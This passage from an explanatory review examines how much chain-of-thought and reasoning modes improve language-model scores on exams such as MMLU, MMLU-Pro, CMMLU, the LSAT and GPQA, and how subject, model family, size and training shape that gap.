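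Gekhman and colleagues used web searches to check every fact stated in Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning, then compared chains that contained at least one false fact with chains that contained none. On SimpleQA-Verified, 26.4% of the chains with a false fact led to a correct answer, compared with 41.4% of the others. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 32.2% and 71.1%.

Hard questions could explain part of this, since they produce both more false facts and more wrong answers. When the researchers compared chains for the same question, the difference was much smaller but still there. They also calculated that keeping only the chains whose facts were all correct would raise accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on the first set and from 56.9% to 59.8% on the second.

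Reasoning models can often notice and repair a mistake, which the 98% calculation leaves out. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compared models trained to think at length with ordinary instruction-tuned models on six exams. The thinking models were more accurate on four, because they either made fewer errors or recovered from more. On MathVista and MMMU, two exams that include images, 32% to 45% of the thinking models' replies contained a logical failure, compared with 53% to 55% for the ordinary models. Both kinds of model were right in 96% to 99% of replies with no detected failure.

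On LogiQA2, a set of logic questions, the ordinary models scored 58.4%, higher than the thinking models, and were also better at recovering from errors. The paper attributes this to LogiQA2 mainly rewarding pattern recognition. Differences in training could also be responsible, since the comparison is between different models.

### Abandoning a correct answer

A chain can also lead a model away from an answer it would have given immediately. Hoshino and colleagues give the example of an MMLU question about the stage of planning at which an organization carries out a situation analysis. The correct answer is "Defining the program". In one chain, a model reasoned that detailed analysis belongs to "Planning the program" and chose that instead. The chain contains no obvious mistake, and another chain contains much the same argument for the correct option.

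*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) forced an answer at successive points in the reasoning to see how a model's choice changes. On multiple-choice and numerical questions, the answer changed briefly and then reverted about three times per chain. Most of these changes can't affect the score, because the model returns to its earlier answer before it finishes.

The harm comes from changes that last, and there are few good measurements of them. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) report that reasoning models increasingly abandoned correct answers when the researchers made them continue by adding the word "Wait". However, the paper's accuracy percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of correct answers on its 60 competition problems, so it is weak evidence for how often this happens. The Gemma 3 results are more convincing. Those models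 became less consistent on questions they had been getting right nearly every time, so writing out steps must have led them to wrong answers on some tries.

Models write more when a question is hard, so the fact that long chains often come with wrong answers doesn't prove that length causes errors. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) used a better test, limiting the length of reasoning on questions about what other people know or believe, and shorter reasoning reduced the failures. The models also tended to start from the listed options and look for a justification. They did better when they had to reason first and then match their conclusion to an option.

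Overthinking doesn't always lower accuracy. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) compared Qwen3 models with thinking on and off on simple questions, and found little evidence that thinking significantly lowered accuracy for most types of answer, though it did make replies slower.

### Tasks that are harder to do in words

People can often learn a pattern without being able to explain it. In a typical experiment, they see strings of letters that follow hidden rules and then judge whether new strings fit. They do this fairly well, but they do worse when asked to put their reasoning into words. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Liu and colleagues in which language models also became less accurate on such tasks when they reasoned first. The cause may differ, though. A model that reads many examples at once may pick up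 statistical regularities that a few written rules leave out.

Some recent reasoning models still do worse on simple tasks when they write out steps. *SyntaxBench* (October 2026) tests operations on individual characters, such as recognizing palindromes. With one solved example in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B scored 89.9% with thinking off and less with it on. Gemma 4 31B did equally well either way on four tasks where its scores were close to the maximum. The paper suggests that reasoning made the format of Qwen's answers more variable, so some of the loss may come from formatting rather than wrong conclusions.

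*BrainBench* (2026) found that extended thinking had mixed effects on trick questions that test common sense. It helped when a question depended on social context, because the model could reconsider an overly literal reading. It hurt on some questions about everyday physics and the scope of a word, where the model's first answer was sometimes right.

Outside researchers can't run the same on-and-off comparison on flagship models that always reason.

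## Why the gap differs between subjects

Writing out steps helps most when a question needs a calculation or a series of formal deductions, and adds little in most other subjects. There is strong evidence of this for models released up to 2024. Reasoning models seem to follow much the same pattern, but they also gain on some verbal questions where older models did not.

### A survey of 110 papers

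Sprague and colleagues, who ran the experiment on planning and calculation, also surveyed the research on where chain of thought helps. They went through all 4,642 papers from three conferences in 2024 and kept those that tested the same model on the same questions with and without written steps. This left 110 papers with 1,218 comparisons. If a paper tried several prompts, they used the best one for each setting. They left out models trained to reason, majority voting and models with external tools.

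The average gap was 14.2 points for symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or tracking objects), 12.3 for mathematics and 6.9 for logic. For all other tasks, the average score rose by 0.7 points with chain of thought, from 56.1% to 56.8%. Sprague and colleagues don't consider this a success for the method, since it uses more computation than a direct answer.

Some tasks outside the three leading categories also had large gaps, but many of these involve logic or arithmetic. One BIG-Bench Hard task is about navigation but mostly requires counting steps. In MMLU's "moral scenarios", each question requires the model to judge two separate situations and combine the results. A set of legal questions on civil procedure also benefited from chain-of-thought. These explanations are plausible, but Sprague and colleagues proposed them after seeing the results, and it is easy to find some logic in almost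 any task.

The survey may also understate the gap in mathematics, where models are especially likely to reason when asked only for the answer.

### Fourteen models on 20 sets of questions

Sprague and colleagues then tested 14 models themselves, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They found that direct answers nearly always came within the first 60 characters of the reply, which leaves little room for reasoning. The table shows their averages for prompts without solved examples.

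| Kind of question | Answer only | Chain of thought | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 22.6 | 50.2 | +27.6 |
| Symbolic and formal logic | 45.2 | 56.1 | +10.9 |
| Knowledge | 73.3 | 77.5 | +4.2 |
| Reasoning in everyday language | 58.3 | 60.3 | +2.0 |
| Common sense | 74.8 | 75.7 | +0.9 |

The mathematics average covers GSM8K, a version of GSM8K with larger numbers, MATH and GPQA. On GPQA, every model scored between 18% and 29% in both settings, about what guessing would give. Llama 2 7B, which had the lowest average in every row of the table, got the highest chain-of-thought score on GPQA (28.3%), while GPT-4o got 23.7%. Perhaps the questions were too hard for all 14 models, or perhaps something was wrong with the test. Either way, these results can't show whether writing out steps helps with graduate-level science. Without GPQA, the mathematics average is about 22% for answer-only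 and 59% for chain-of-thought, a gap of 37 points.

The knowledge average also combines four very different exams. The average gap was 10.3 points on MMLU-Pro, 3.2 on MMLU, and 2.5 and 0.8 on two sets of school science questions. MMLU-Pro therefore accounts for about three fifths of the gain in this row, and it contains a lot of mathematics and physics.

Many of the smaller gains could be chance. Sprague and colleagues ran 182 significance tests on the 13 sets in the last three rows, one for each model and set. Only 59 gains passed their strict threshold, 26 of them on MMLU or MMLU-Pro. StrategyQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and MuSR, which includes long murder mysteries, were both designed to need several steps. Ten models improved significantly on StrategyQA and six on MuSR. The remaining significant gains were on several other sets.

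### The equals-sign test

To find out which MMLU questions benefit, Sprague and colleagues divided them by a simple rule: does the question, or the model's chain-of-thought reply, contain an equals sign? About 10% of the questions met this condition. The overall gap is then a weighted average:

gap = s · g₁ + (1 − s) · g₂

GPT-4o's total gap between chain-of-thought and answer-only scores was 4.2 points. The 10.3% of questions with an equals sign contributed 2.4 points, and the other 89.7% contributed 1.8. Dividing each contribution by its share of questions gives a gap of 2.4/0.103 ≈ 23 points on questions with an equals sign and 1.8/0.897 ≈ 2 points on the rest.

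The paper's summary says that questions with an equals sign account for "as much as 95%" of the gain on MMLU. The share varies greatly between models:

| Model | MMLU gap | From questions with "=" | From the rest | Share with "=", MMLU | Share with "=", MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.9 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 94% | 98% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2 | 2.3 | 0.9 | 72% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 4.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 58% | 97% |
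| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.5 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 53% | 81% |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.0 | 0.6 | 5.4 | 10% | 80% |

Across all 14 models, the median share was about 62% on MMLU and 89% on MMLU-Pro. The models with the highest shares on MMLU have small gaps, so a few questions can change their shares a lot. Llama 2 7B gained almost entirely on questions without an equals sign, which calculation can't easily explain. One possible explanation is that the model favours certain letters when it answers immediately, a bias that written steps often reduce.

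The equals sign is only a rough marker of calculation, since it misses arithmetic written in words and includes definitions and computer code. The rule also covers the model's reply, so it partly measures the model's working method, and nobody can apply it fully before running the test. Sprague and colleagues found the rule by training a statistical classifier on part of MMLU and MMLU-Pro, so they selected it for working on these exams. Even so, the result is fairly robust. When Hoshino and colleagues sorted MMLU by whole subject, GPT-4o gained 1.56 points on the recall subjects, close to the 2 points calculated here for questions without an equals sign.

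### Subject names can be misleading

Writing out steps raised Llama 3.1 70B's score on MMLU-Pro by 23.8 points in both mathematics (from 44.5% to 68.3%) and business (from 44.0% to 67.8%). Sprague and colleagues found that many of the business questions involve calculations.

Wang and colleagues, who created MMLU-Pro, print one of them. Ms. Chen buys a used car worth $1,650 by paying $50 down and $1,840 in monthly instalments over two years. What annual interest rate does she pay? She pays $1,890 in total, which is $240 more than the car is worth, and she borrowed $1,600. The textbook formula is:

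rate = (2 × payments per year × extra cost) / [amount borrowed × (number of payments + 1)]

= (2 × 12 × 240) / (1,600 × 25) = 0.144, or 14.4%

GPT-4o wrote out its working but did not subtract the down payment from the price. It got 15% and chose the nearest option, 15.2%. The question is in the exam's business category, but it is much more like a mathematics problem than a question about marketing terms.

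The gap in points also depends on how high the answer-only score already is. If a model scores 93% without steps, the gap can't exceed 7 points. Sprague and colleagues therefore also report the share of errors that chain of thought removes:

error reduction = gap / (100 − answer-only score)

Chain of thought removed 57% of Llama 3.1 70B's errors in medical genetics, one of the three largest reductions among MMLU subjects. But the subject has only 100 questions, so the rise from 93% to 97% is a difference of four answers. The same model's rise from 82.3% to 94.7% on 378 elementary mathematics questions is much stronger evidence of a benefit.

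### How MMLU-Pro widened the gap

By 2024 the best models scored between 86% and 88% on MMLU, so their scores barely distinguished them. Wang and colleagues built MMLU-Pro to be harder and to require more reasoning. Three of their changes probably made the gap larger.

MMLU-Pro first dropped every MMLU question that more than four of eight small models answered correctly, 5,886 out of 13,937. This removed more than half the questions in history and psychology but only 16% of those in mathematics. Small models can answer many history questions from memory, so the filter mostly removed questions that don't require step-by-step reasoning.

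Second, they added 5,222 new questions from a website of science problems and two collections of university-level problems. Nearly all the new questions were in science, mathematics, business, economics and psychology.

| Subject | Questions in MMLU | Removed as too easy | Questions in MMLU-Pro | New questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1,063 | 16% | 1,351 | 37% |
| Physics | 629 | 27% | 1,299 | 68% |
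| Chemistry | 303 | 27% | 1,132 | 84% |
| Engineering | 145 | 38% | 969 | 93% |
| Business | 437 | 60% | 789 | 80% |
| Law | 1,763 | 35% | 1,101 | 0% |
| Health | 1,562 | 44% | 818 | 0% |
| History | 930 | 57% | 381 | 0% |

Mathematics, physics, chemistry and engineering together make up 15% of MMLU and 39% of MMLU-Pro.

Third, GPT-4-Turbo wrote extra wrong options so that most questions had ten. With more options, a model that can't work out the answer is less likely to guess it correctly.

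The equals-sign figures give a rough idea of how much the mix of questions matters. GPT-4o's gap in that analysis was 4.2 points on MMLU and 17.7 on MMLU-Pro, where 44.1% of questions had an equals sign. If each kind of question had kept its MMLU gap, the new mix alone would have produced:

0.441 × 23.3 + 0.559 × 2.0 = 11.4 points

So the change in the mix of questions explains about 7 of the 13.5 extra points. The other 6 or so come from a wider gap on questions with an equals sign, which was 39 points on MMLU-Pro and 23 on MMLU. MMLU-Pro's harder problems and additional answer options could both contribute to that wider gap.

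Wang and colleagues measured the gap on both exams for five models:

| Model | MMLU, answer only | MMLU, chain of thought | Gap | MMLU-Pro, answer only | MMLU-Pro, chain of thought | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.2 | 88.7 | +1.5 | 53.5 | 72.6 | +19.1 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 86.7 | 86.5 | −0.2 | 48.4 | 63.7 | +15.3 |
| Phi-3-medium | 78.0 | 79.4 | +1.4 | 47.5 | 55.7 | +8.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 66.6 | 62.7 | −3.9 | 31.5 | 35.4 | +3.9 |
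| Gemma-7B | 66.0 | 62.4 | −3.6 | 27.0 | 33.7 | +6.7 |

All five models gained more from chain of thought on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU. On MMLU, two models improved slightly, GPT-4-Turbo hardly changed, and only Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B, both base models, clearly did worse. The table therefore only partly supports the paper's claim that chain of thought hurts performance on MMLU. Even these two declines are uncertain, because Wang and colleagues found that rewording the prompt usually changed MMLU scores by 4 to 5 points. Rewording changed MMLU-Pro scores by only about 2 points, far less than GPT-4o's gap.

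Sprague and colleagues found small gains on MMLU for all 14 models they tested. For GPT-4o they measured a gap of 4.1 points, compared with 1.5 in the table. Most of this difference comes from the answer-only scores (83.4% and 87.2%), since the two papers' chain-of-thought scores are close (87.5% and 88.7%).

### Science and arts in Chinese schools

A Chinese school exam shows the same contrast between subjects, but most of the gaps are negative. For *E-EVAL*, Hou, Ao and colleagues (2024) collected 4,351 four-option questions from primary, middle and high schools, mainly from local homework and mock exams. They classed 13 subjects as arts, including history, politics and languages, and ten as science. They tested 15 models with five solved examples in the prompt. The examples showed either the answers alone or the working as well.

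| Model | Arts, answer only | Arts, chain of thought | Gap | Science, answer only | Science, chain of thought | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-72B | 92.6 | 92.6 | 0.0 | 83.7 | 83.8 | +0.1 |
| ERNIE-Bot 4.0 | 91.8 | 90.1 | −1.7 | 76.6 | 77.4 | +0.8 |
| Yi-34B | 88.3 | 81.2 | −7.1 | 72.4 | 70.6 | −1.8 |
| GPT-4 | 78.0 | 73.2 | −4.8 | 68.4 | 59.8 | −8.6 |
| ChatGPT | 63.1 | 57.5 | −5.6 | 48.9 | 45.7 | −3.2 |
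| Chinese-LLaMA-2-13B | 44.2 | 35.2 | −9.0 | 31.9 | 30.7 | −1.2 |

Hou and colleagues conclude that chain of thought helps only in difficult science subjects. They suggest that arts questions depend more on broad background knowledge, and that step-by-step reasoning can mislead a model. However, chain of thought also lowered science scores for 10 of the 15 models. One of the 15 scored only 14.4% in the answer-only setting, well below what guessing would achieve, probably because the scoring program couldn't read its replies. Without that model, chain of thought lowered scores by an average of 4.8 points in arts and 2.2 in science.

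Chain of thought looks somewhat better when mathematics is taken alone. Hou and colleagues report mathematics scores for five models at three school levels. Chain of thought raised eight of the 15 scores, lowered four and left three unchanged. The largest change was GPT-4's fall from 43.0% to 28.2% in high-school mathematics. That fall is surprising because chain of thought helped later GPT models so much on other mathematics problems. The researchers used text patterns to find the chosen letters. This method may have missed some answers and so lowered some chain-of-thought scores.

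### Verbal logic on a law-school admission test

The LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, tests reading and logic, not legal knowledge. Sprague and colleagues tested 14 models on three kinds of LSAT question. On average, writing out reasoning steps before answering lowered scores by 0.4 points in reading comprehension and 0.7 points in logical reasoning (questions about short arguments), and raised them by about 2 points in analytical reasoning.

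The gap is unexpectedly small for analytical reasoning questions. These are puzzles with strict rules, which should suit chain of thought, but written steps can't help much if the model gets them wrong. Even GPT-4o scored only 37.8% with steps, up from 30.0% without them, and guessing would give 20%. In one puzzle, six of eight students give reports over three days, and the model has to pick the schedule that breaks no rule. One rule is that Olivia and Robert can't report in the afternoon. In a sample reply, Llama 3.1 70B said that the first schedule didn't directly violate any condition, although that schedule had Robert reporting in the afternoon. It then objected that George wasn't on the schedule, although the rules allow him to be left out.

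*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, which have built-in reasoning, on 1,037 LSAT questions with thinking on and off. Thinking added 3.4 points for GPT-5 and 2.5 for Claude. Claude gained 3.9 points in logical reasoning but only 0.2 in reading comprehension. Both models were already very accurate without thinking, and GPT-5's gain removed about half of its remaining errors.

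On a separate test of 77 questions, thinking corrected four of GPT-5's answers and six of Claude's, and changed no correct answers to wrong ones. GPT-5's four corrections are too few to rule out chance. The larger test is more informative, and suggests that training models to reason has extended the benefit of thinking from formal problems to arguments in ordinary language. But the newer models differ from the older ones in many other ways, so this training may not be the only cause.

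### Humanities, social sciences and medicine

Lei and colleagues' MMLU results for Qwen3-32B seem to contradict the older pattern. Thinking raised scores by about 6 points both in the humanities and in science and mathematics, compared with strictly instructing the model not to reason.

Error reduction gives a different picture:

| Subject area | Errors without reasoning | Errors with thinking | Errors removed |
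|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities | 28.7% | 22.7% | 21% |
| Social sciences | 12.1% | 9.8% | 19% |
| Science and mathematics | 16.0% | 10.1% | 37% |

Chain of thought removed more than a third of the errors in science and mathematics, and about a fifth in the other two areas. MMLU counts formal logic and moral scenarios as humanities, and both involve step-by-step work that benefits from chain of thought. The humanities result therefore doesn't show that chain of thought helps much with history or literature.

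Other models share Qwen3-32B's tendency to reason without being asked in science and mathematics. All four models that Lei and colleagues compared by subject area gave bare answers least often in these subjects, although they also scored highest in them.

*When to Think and When to Look* (2025) gives more direct evidence on individual subjects, for models that accept images as well as text. It compared thinking models with ordinary instruction-tuned versions, averaging accuracy over ten attempts at each question. The thinking models had no consistent advantage in literature, history, art, music, sociology, psychology or public health. Small and medium-sized models benefited from thinking in subjects that depend more on reasoning. The paper scores each model relative to the others, so its results show where thinking helped but not by how many points.

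The MMLU breakdown doesn't show the gap for medicine, because the exam's official grouping puts medical subjects in a mixed category that Lei and colleagues left out. On the medical exam MedMCQA, GPT-4o gained slightly when prompted to reason step by step, and models trained to reason may gain more.

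## Why the gap differs between model families

Training largely determines how much a model gains from writing out steps. The gap widens when training improves the model's written reasoning and narrows when it improves the answers the model gives immediately. Developers train for both in different ways, so two models of the same size can have quite different gaps on the same exam.

### Models from before reasoning training

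In 2022 Hyung Won Chung and colleagues at Google did an early comparison of answer-only and chain-of-thought scoring on MMLU. Their base model, PaLM, scored lower when it wrote out steps than when it answered directly. They then trained it to follow instructions, using some examples with worked reasoning. The score of the resulting model, Flan-PaLM, dropped less when it wrote out steps. In 2024, tests by MMLU-Pro's creators found that writing out steps still lowered the MMLU scores of the base models Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B by almost 4 points.

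Training to follow instructions didn't always prevent the loss. In *CMMLU*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced a Chinese exam with 11,528 four-option questions in 67 subjects, from physics to Chinese driving rules. They tested six chat models with two prompts, one asking for the answer directly and the other asking for a step-by-step analysis. Neither prompt included solved examples. The last column shows how much the share of replies without a readable answer changed when the models wrote out steps.

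| Model | Answer only | Chain of thought | Gap | Gap in science and mathematics | Change in unreadable replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 53.1 | 52.7 | −0.4 | +1.4 | +0.6 |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 49.6 | 49.3 | −0.3 | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| BatGPT-15B | 45.3 | 42.9 | −2.4 | −3.5 | +1.4 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 58.8 | 52.8 | −6.0 | −2.5 | +3.9 |
| InternLM-20B | 53.5 | 43.3 | −10.2 | −9.8 | +3.9 |
| Xverse-13B | 53.0 | 39.3 | −13.7 | −9.6 | +19.8 |

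None of the six gained overall. Li and colleagues read some of the replies and found that models often gave an option's wording instead of its letter, or surrounded the letter with text that the extraction patterns couldn't handle. This could explain all of Xverse's loss. If all its extra unreadable replies contained the right answer, its chain-of-thought score would be 59.0%, 6 points above its answer-only score. Under the same generous assumption, InternLM would reach only 47.2%, 6 points below its answer-only score, and Baichuan2 would still be 2 points below its own. Unless the patterns also misread many of the replies they did match, these two models did answer worse with chain-of-thought prompting.

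Some CMMLU questions list several statements and ask which combination is true. One of them makes four claims about the force that air pressure differences exert on wind, and its options are combinations such as "1, 3 and 4". Chain-of-thought prompting should help here, because the model can check the claims one by one. On questions of this type, it raised ChatGLM2's score from 28.8% to 36.7% but lowered Baichuan2's from 47.7% to 35.6%.

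Newer instruction-tuned models do better with chain-of-thought. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) tested three models on 800 MMLU questions and carefully extracted their answers. Chain-of-thought raised the score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by 4.6 points and that of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by 2.5, with an average gain of 3.2 across all three models. The Qwen and Llama models differed far more on HumanEval, a programming test, where chain-of-thought lowered the Qwen model's score by 28.7 points and raised the Llama model's by 9.1. A model's gap on one kind of task therefore doesn't reliably predict its gap on another.

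Newer models also have less room to improve on CMMLU. GPT-4, the best model in the paper's main results, averaged 71%, while the larger base model in *DeepSeek-V4* scores 90.8%.

### Telling a reasoning model to think step by step

Reasoning models write out steps whether or not the prompt asks for them, so asking should make little difference. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* by giving the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond to five ordinary models and three reasoning models. One prompt told the model to answer directly without any explanation or thinking, and another told it to think step by step. Each model answered each question 25 times under each prompt, which removes much of the sampling noise.

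Among the non-reasoning models, telling the model to think step by step raised average accuracy most for Gemini 2.0 Flash (13.5 points) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (11.7 points). GPT-4o-mini gained least, at 4.4 points, which was not statistically significant. Accuracy hardly changed for the reasoning models, with o3-mini gaining 2.9 points, o4-mini gaining 3.1, and Gemini 2.5 Flash losing 3.3, though their replies took 20% to 80% longer.

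Meincke and colleagues also counted the questions that a model got right on all 25 tries. When told to think step by step, Gemini 1.5 Pro did this on about 34 fewer questions (17.2% of the set), even though the instruction generally raised the ordinary models' average accuracy. Occasional errors lower this count sharply. A model with a 99% chance of being right on each try gets all 25 right 78% of the time (0.99²⁵), but at 95% the figure is 28%. Thinking step by step can therefore help on hard questions and still make a model less dependable on easy ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved on both measures, getting about 20 more questions right on every try.

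An instruction to answer directly affects a reasoning model's visible reply, but the model has normally already reasoned at length before the reply starts. For these models, the experiment therefore compares reasoning followed by a short answer with reasoning followed by an explained answer, so the small change of 3 points doesn't show how much reasoning adds to their scores. To measure the full gap, an evaluator has to switch the reasoning off.

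### The same model with its reasoning mode on and off

Models from at least four families now have results in both modes. The developers report the GPQA Diamond scores below in *Qwen3 Technical Report* and *DeepSeek-V4*. The MMLU-Pro scores come from *General Decision Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which used a sample of 200 questions. *From KMMLU-Redux to KMMLU-Pro* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) provides the scores on KMMLU-Pro, a set of 2,822 questions from recent Korean licensing exams for 14 professions, including medicine, law and accounting.

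| Exam | Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Qwen3-32B | 54.6 | 68.4 | +13.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | Qwen3-235B | 62.9 | 71.1 | +8.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | DeepSeek-V4 (two models) | 71.2 and 72.9 | 87.4 and 89.1 | +16.2 each |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen3.5-4B | 38.0 | 71.5 | +33.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen3.8-27B | 56.5 | 83.0 | +26.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.5 | 82.5 | +20.0 |
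| KMMLU-Pro | Qwen3-32B | 58.9 | 61.1 | +2.3 |
| KMMLU-Pro | Qwen3-235B | 62.1 | 68.2 | +6.1 |
| KMMLU-Pro | EXAONE 4.0 32B | 60.0 | 67.7 | +7.7 |
| KMMLU-Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 74.5 | 77.7 | +3.2 |

Every model did better with reasoning on. The gains can be compared only within one exam, and only if the evaluator tested the models the same way. KMMLU-Pro comes closest to a fair comparison of families. EXAONE 4.0, from the South Korean company LG, and Qwen3-32B have the same number of parameters and scored within about a point of each other with reasoning off, but EXAONE gained more than three times as much from reasoning. Claude's small gain is only partly due to its high starting score. Reasoning removed 12% of its errors, compared with 19% of EXAONE's and 6% of Qwen3-32B's.

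These KMMLU-Pro differences are smaller than the full gaps between answer-only and chain-of-thought scores, because Hong and colleagues told the models to reason step by step even when the reasoning mode was off. The differences therefore measure how much trained reasoning adds to prompted step-by-step reasoning.

Duan and colleagues measured 62.5% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on MMLU-Pro with reasoning off, while the lowest MMLU-Pro score that DeepSeek reports for either of its V4 models in any mode is 82.9%. DeepSeek's test probably let the model write its working in the visible reply, which would explain the higher score. In DeepSeek's results, switching the mode changes either model's MMLU-Pro score by at most 4.6 points. Duan and colleagues were studying quick decisions, and their task asked models to choose between options and give probabilities for them. The 20-point difference in the table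 is probably close to the full gap between answer-only and chain-of-thought scores, although the 200-question sample has a margin of error of several points.

Qwen3-8B shows the same effect on GPQA Diamond. Its developers report 39.3% with thinking off and 62.0% with it on, a difference of 22.7 points. Wang and colleagues got 47.9% and 59.1%, a difference of 11.2 points. Their sample prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning in both modes, and the model's replies averaged 1,365 tokens with thinking off.

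### What else changes with the mode

Turning thinking on most obviously makes the reply longer. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) found that, for Qwen3-4B on MMLU's science and mathematics subjects, it raised the average length from 612 to 2,338 tokens and accuracy from 84.5% to 90.3%. On GPQA Diamond, the length rose from 1,504 to 7,615 tokens and accuracy from 42.8% to 53.1%. The comparison can't separate the effect of the extra text from the effect of reasoning in a different style.

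Hong and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on KMMLU-Pro with different allowances of reasoning tokens. Both models' overall scores tended to rise with the allowance, but the extra tokens made little difference on the exams for judicial scriveners, who prepare legal documents, and for herbal pharmacists. Switching reasoning on helped many models with the accountancy exam, which involves a lot of calculation.

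The modes can also be trained separately. DeepSeek trained specialist models for different levels of reasoning effort, with a separate penalty for long replies and a separate limit on text length at each level. It then trained a single model to reproduce the specialists' behaviour. At the highest level, the prompt also includes an instruction to be as thorough as possible. Switching reasoning on raised the GPQA score of each of the two models by 16.2 points, while moving from the "high" level to the highest added only another 0.7 and 1.0 points.

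Evaluators change other settings too. The Qwen Team sampled at a temperature of 0.6 with thinking on and 0.7 with it off, which probably matters little. Hong and colleagues always took the most probable token for models without reasoning, but sampled at random for models with it. They also tried both Korean and English instructions on some reasoning models and kept whichever gave the higher average. The choice of language changed scores by at most half a point for Qwen3-32B, but by 4 to 5 points for QwQ-32B, an earlier reasoning model.

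### Changing the gap by changing the training

Comparisons between released models can't show which part of the training is responsible, because developers differ in data, model design and much else. A better test trains the same model in different ways. Wang and colleagues did this with a Qwen2.5 model of 7 billion parameters and 80,000 mathematics examples. One version learned only from long chains of reasoning, another only from short solutions, and a third from a mixture of both, with a switch between the two modes. These are their scores on MATH-500:

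| Training examples | Thinking on | Thinking off | Tokens per reply with thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long reasoning only | 86.7 | no such mode | no such mode |
| Short solutions only | no such mode | 53.1 | 430 |
| Both | 86.1 | 77.4 | 2,971 |

The two single-mode versions are 33.6 points apart, but the mixed version's scores with thinking on and off differ by only 8.7 points. With thinking on, it scored almost the same as the version trained on reasoning alone, so the gap shrank because its score with thinking off was higher. In that mode, it wrote seven times as much as the version trained on short solutions and often used words like "wait" and "hmm". This extra writing may have raised its score, but it may also have learned more mathematics from the long examples. The results on AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, favour the first explanation. On that test, the mixed version's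 replies with thinking off were short, averaging 854 tokens, and it scored 5.0%, compared with 29.3% with thinking on.

However, the extra text a model writes with thinking off isn't always useful. Wang and colleagues cut the average length of these replies on MATH-500 from 1,085 to 585 tokens while maintaining accuracy. They trained on more examples of short answers, took the long and short examples from different questions, and taught the model to reason before teaching it to switch thinking on and off.

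Training can also improve the immediate answer. Duan and colleagues let a model reason through a question and recorded the probabilities it gave to the options at the end. They trained the same model to give those probabilities at its first token. The method needs neither an answer key nor a stronger model to learn from. They tested it on nearly 11,000 questions with fixed options from 36 datasets, which include exams and many other kinds of judgment.

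| Starting model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Immediate answer after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 61.4 | 70.7 | 71.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 73.8 | 79.5 | 79.2 |

After training, the models' immediate answers were about as accurate as the answers the original models gave after reasoning. Models with the same knowledge and number of layers can therefore get very different answer-only scores. Some of the improvement may come from format, since the trained models could only choose a valid option, while an ordinary model's invalid reply counted as an error. There may also still be a gap on long calculations that the averages don't show, since training doesn't remove the limit on how much a model can compute before its first token.

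The Qwen Team's training results for Qwen3-32B show that the gap changed during development. The team first taught the model to produce long chains of thought, using only problems that an earlier model couldn't solve without steps. In the second stage, they used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers to 3,995 problems. The third stage introduced the non-thinking mode, and the fourth rewarded good performance on more than 20 kinds of general task. The fourth stage barely changed the GPQA score with thinking on, from 69.0% to 68.4%, but raised the score with thinking off from 50.4% to 54.6%, which narrowed the gap from 18.6 to 13.8 points. On MMLU-Redux, the gap widened slightly, from 4.3 to 5.2 points, because the score with thinking off fell by a point. General training can thus change the gap without making the model better or worse at reasoning.

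### Size

The same team tested all eight models in the Qwen3 family, which range from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters. In this table, "distillation" means the model learned mainly from the outputs of a larger Qwen3 model, and "full" means it went through all four stages above.

| Model | Training | MMLU-Redux, off | MMLU-Redux, on | Gap | GPQA Diamond, off | GPQA Diamond, on | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
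| Qwen3-0.6B | distillation | 44.6 | 55.6 | +11.0 | 22.9 | 27.9 | +5.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | distillation | 64.4 | 73.9 | +9.5 | 28.6 | 40.1 | +11.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | distillation | 77.3 | 83.7 | +6.4 | 41.7 | 55.9 | +14.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | distillation | 79.5 | 87.5 | +8.0 | 39.3 | 62.0 | +22.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | distillation | 82.0 | 88.6 | +6.6 | 54.8 | 64.0 | +9.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | distillation | 84.1 | 89.5 | +5.4 | 54.8 | 65.8 | +11.0 |
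| Qwen3-32B | full | 85.7 | 90.9 | +5.2 | 54.6 | 68.4 | +13.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | full | 89.2 | 92.7 | +3.5 | 62.9 | 71.1 | +8.2 |

On both MMLU-Redux and C-Eval, the gap mostly shrinks as the models get larger. On C-Eval it falls from 7.8 points for the smallest model to 3.5 for the largest. The 0.6B model gained more points on MMLU-Redux than the 235B model because it had far more errors to correct, even though thinking removed a smaller share of them (20%, compared with 32%).

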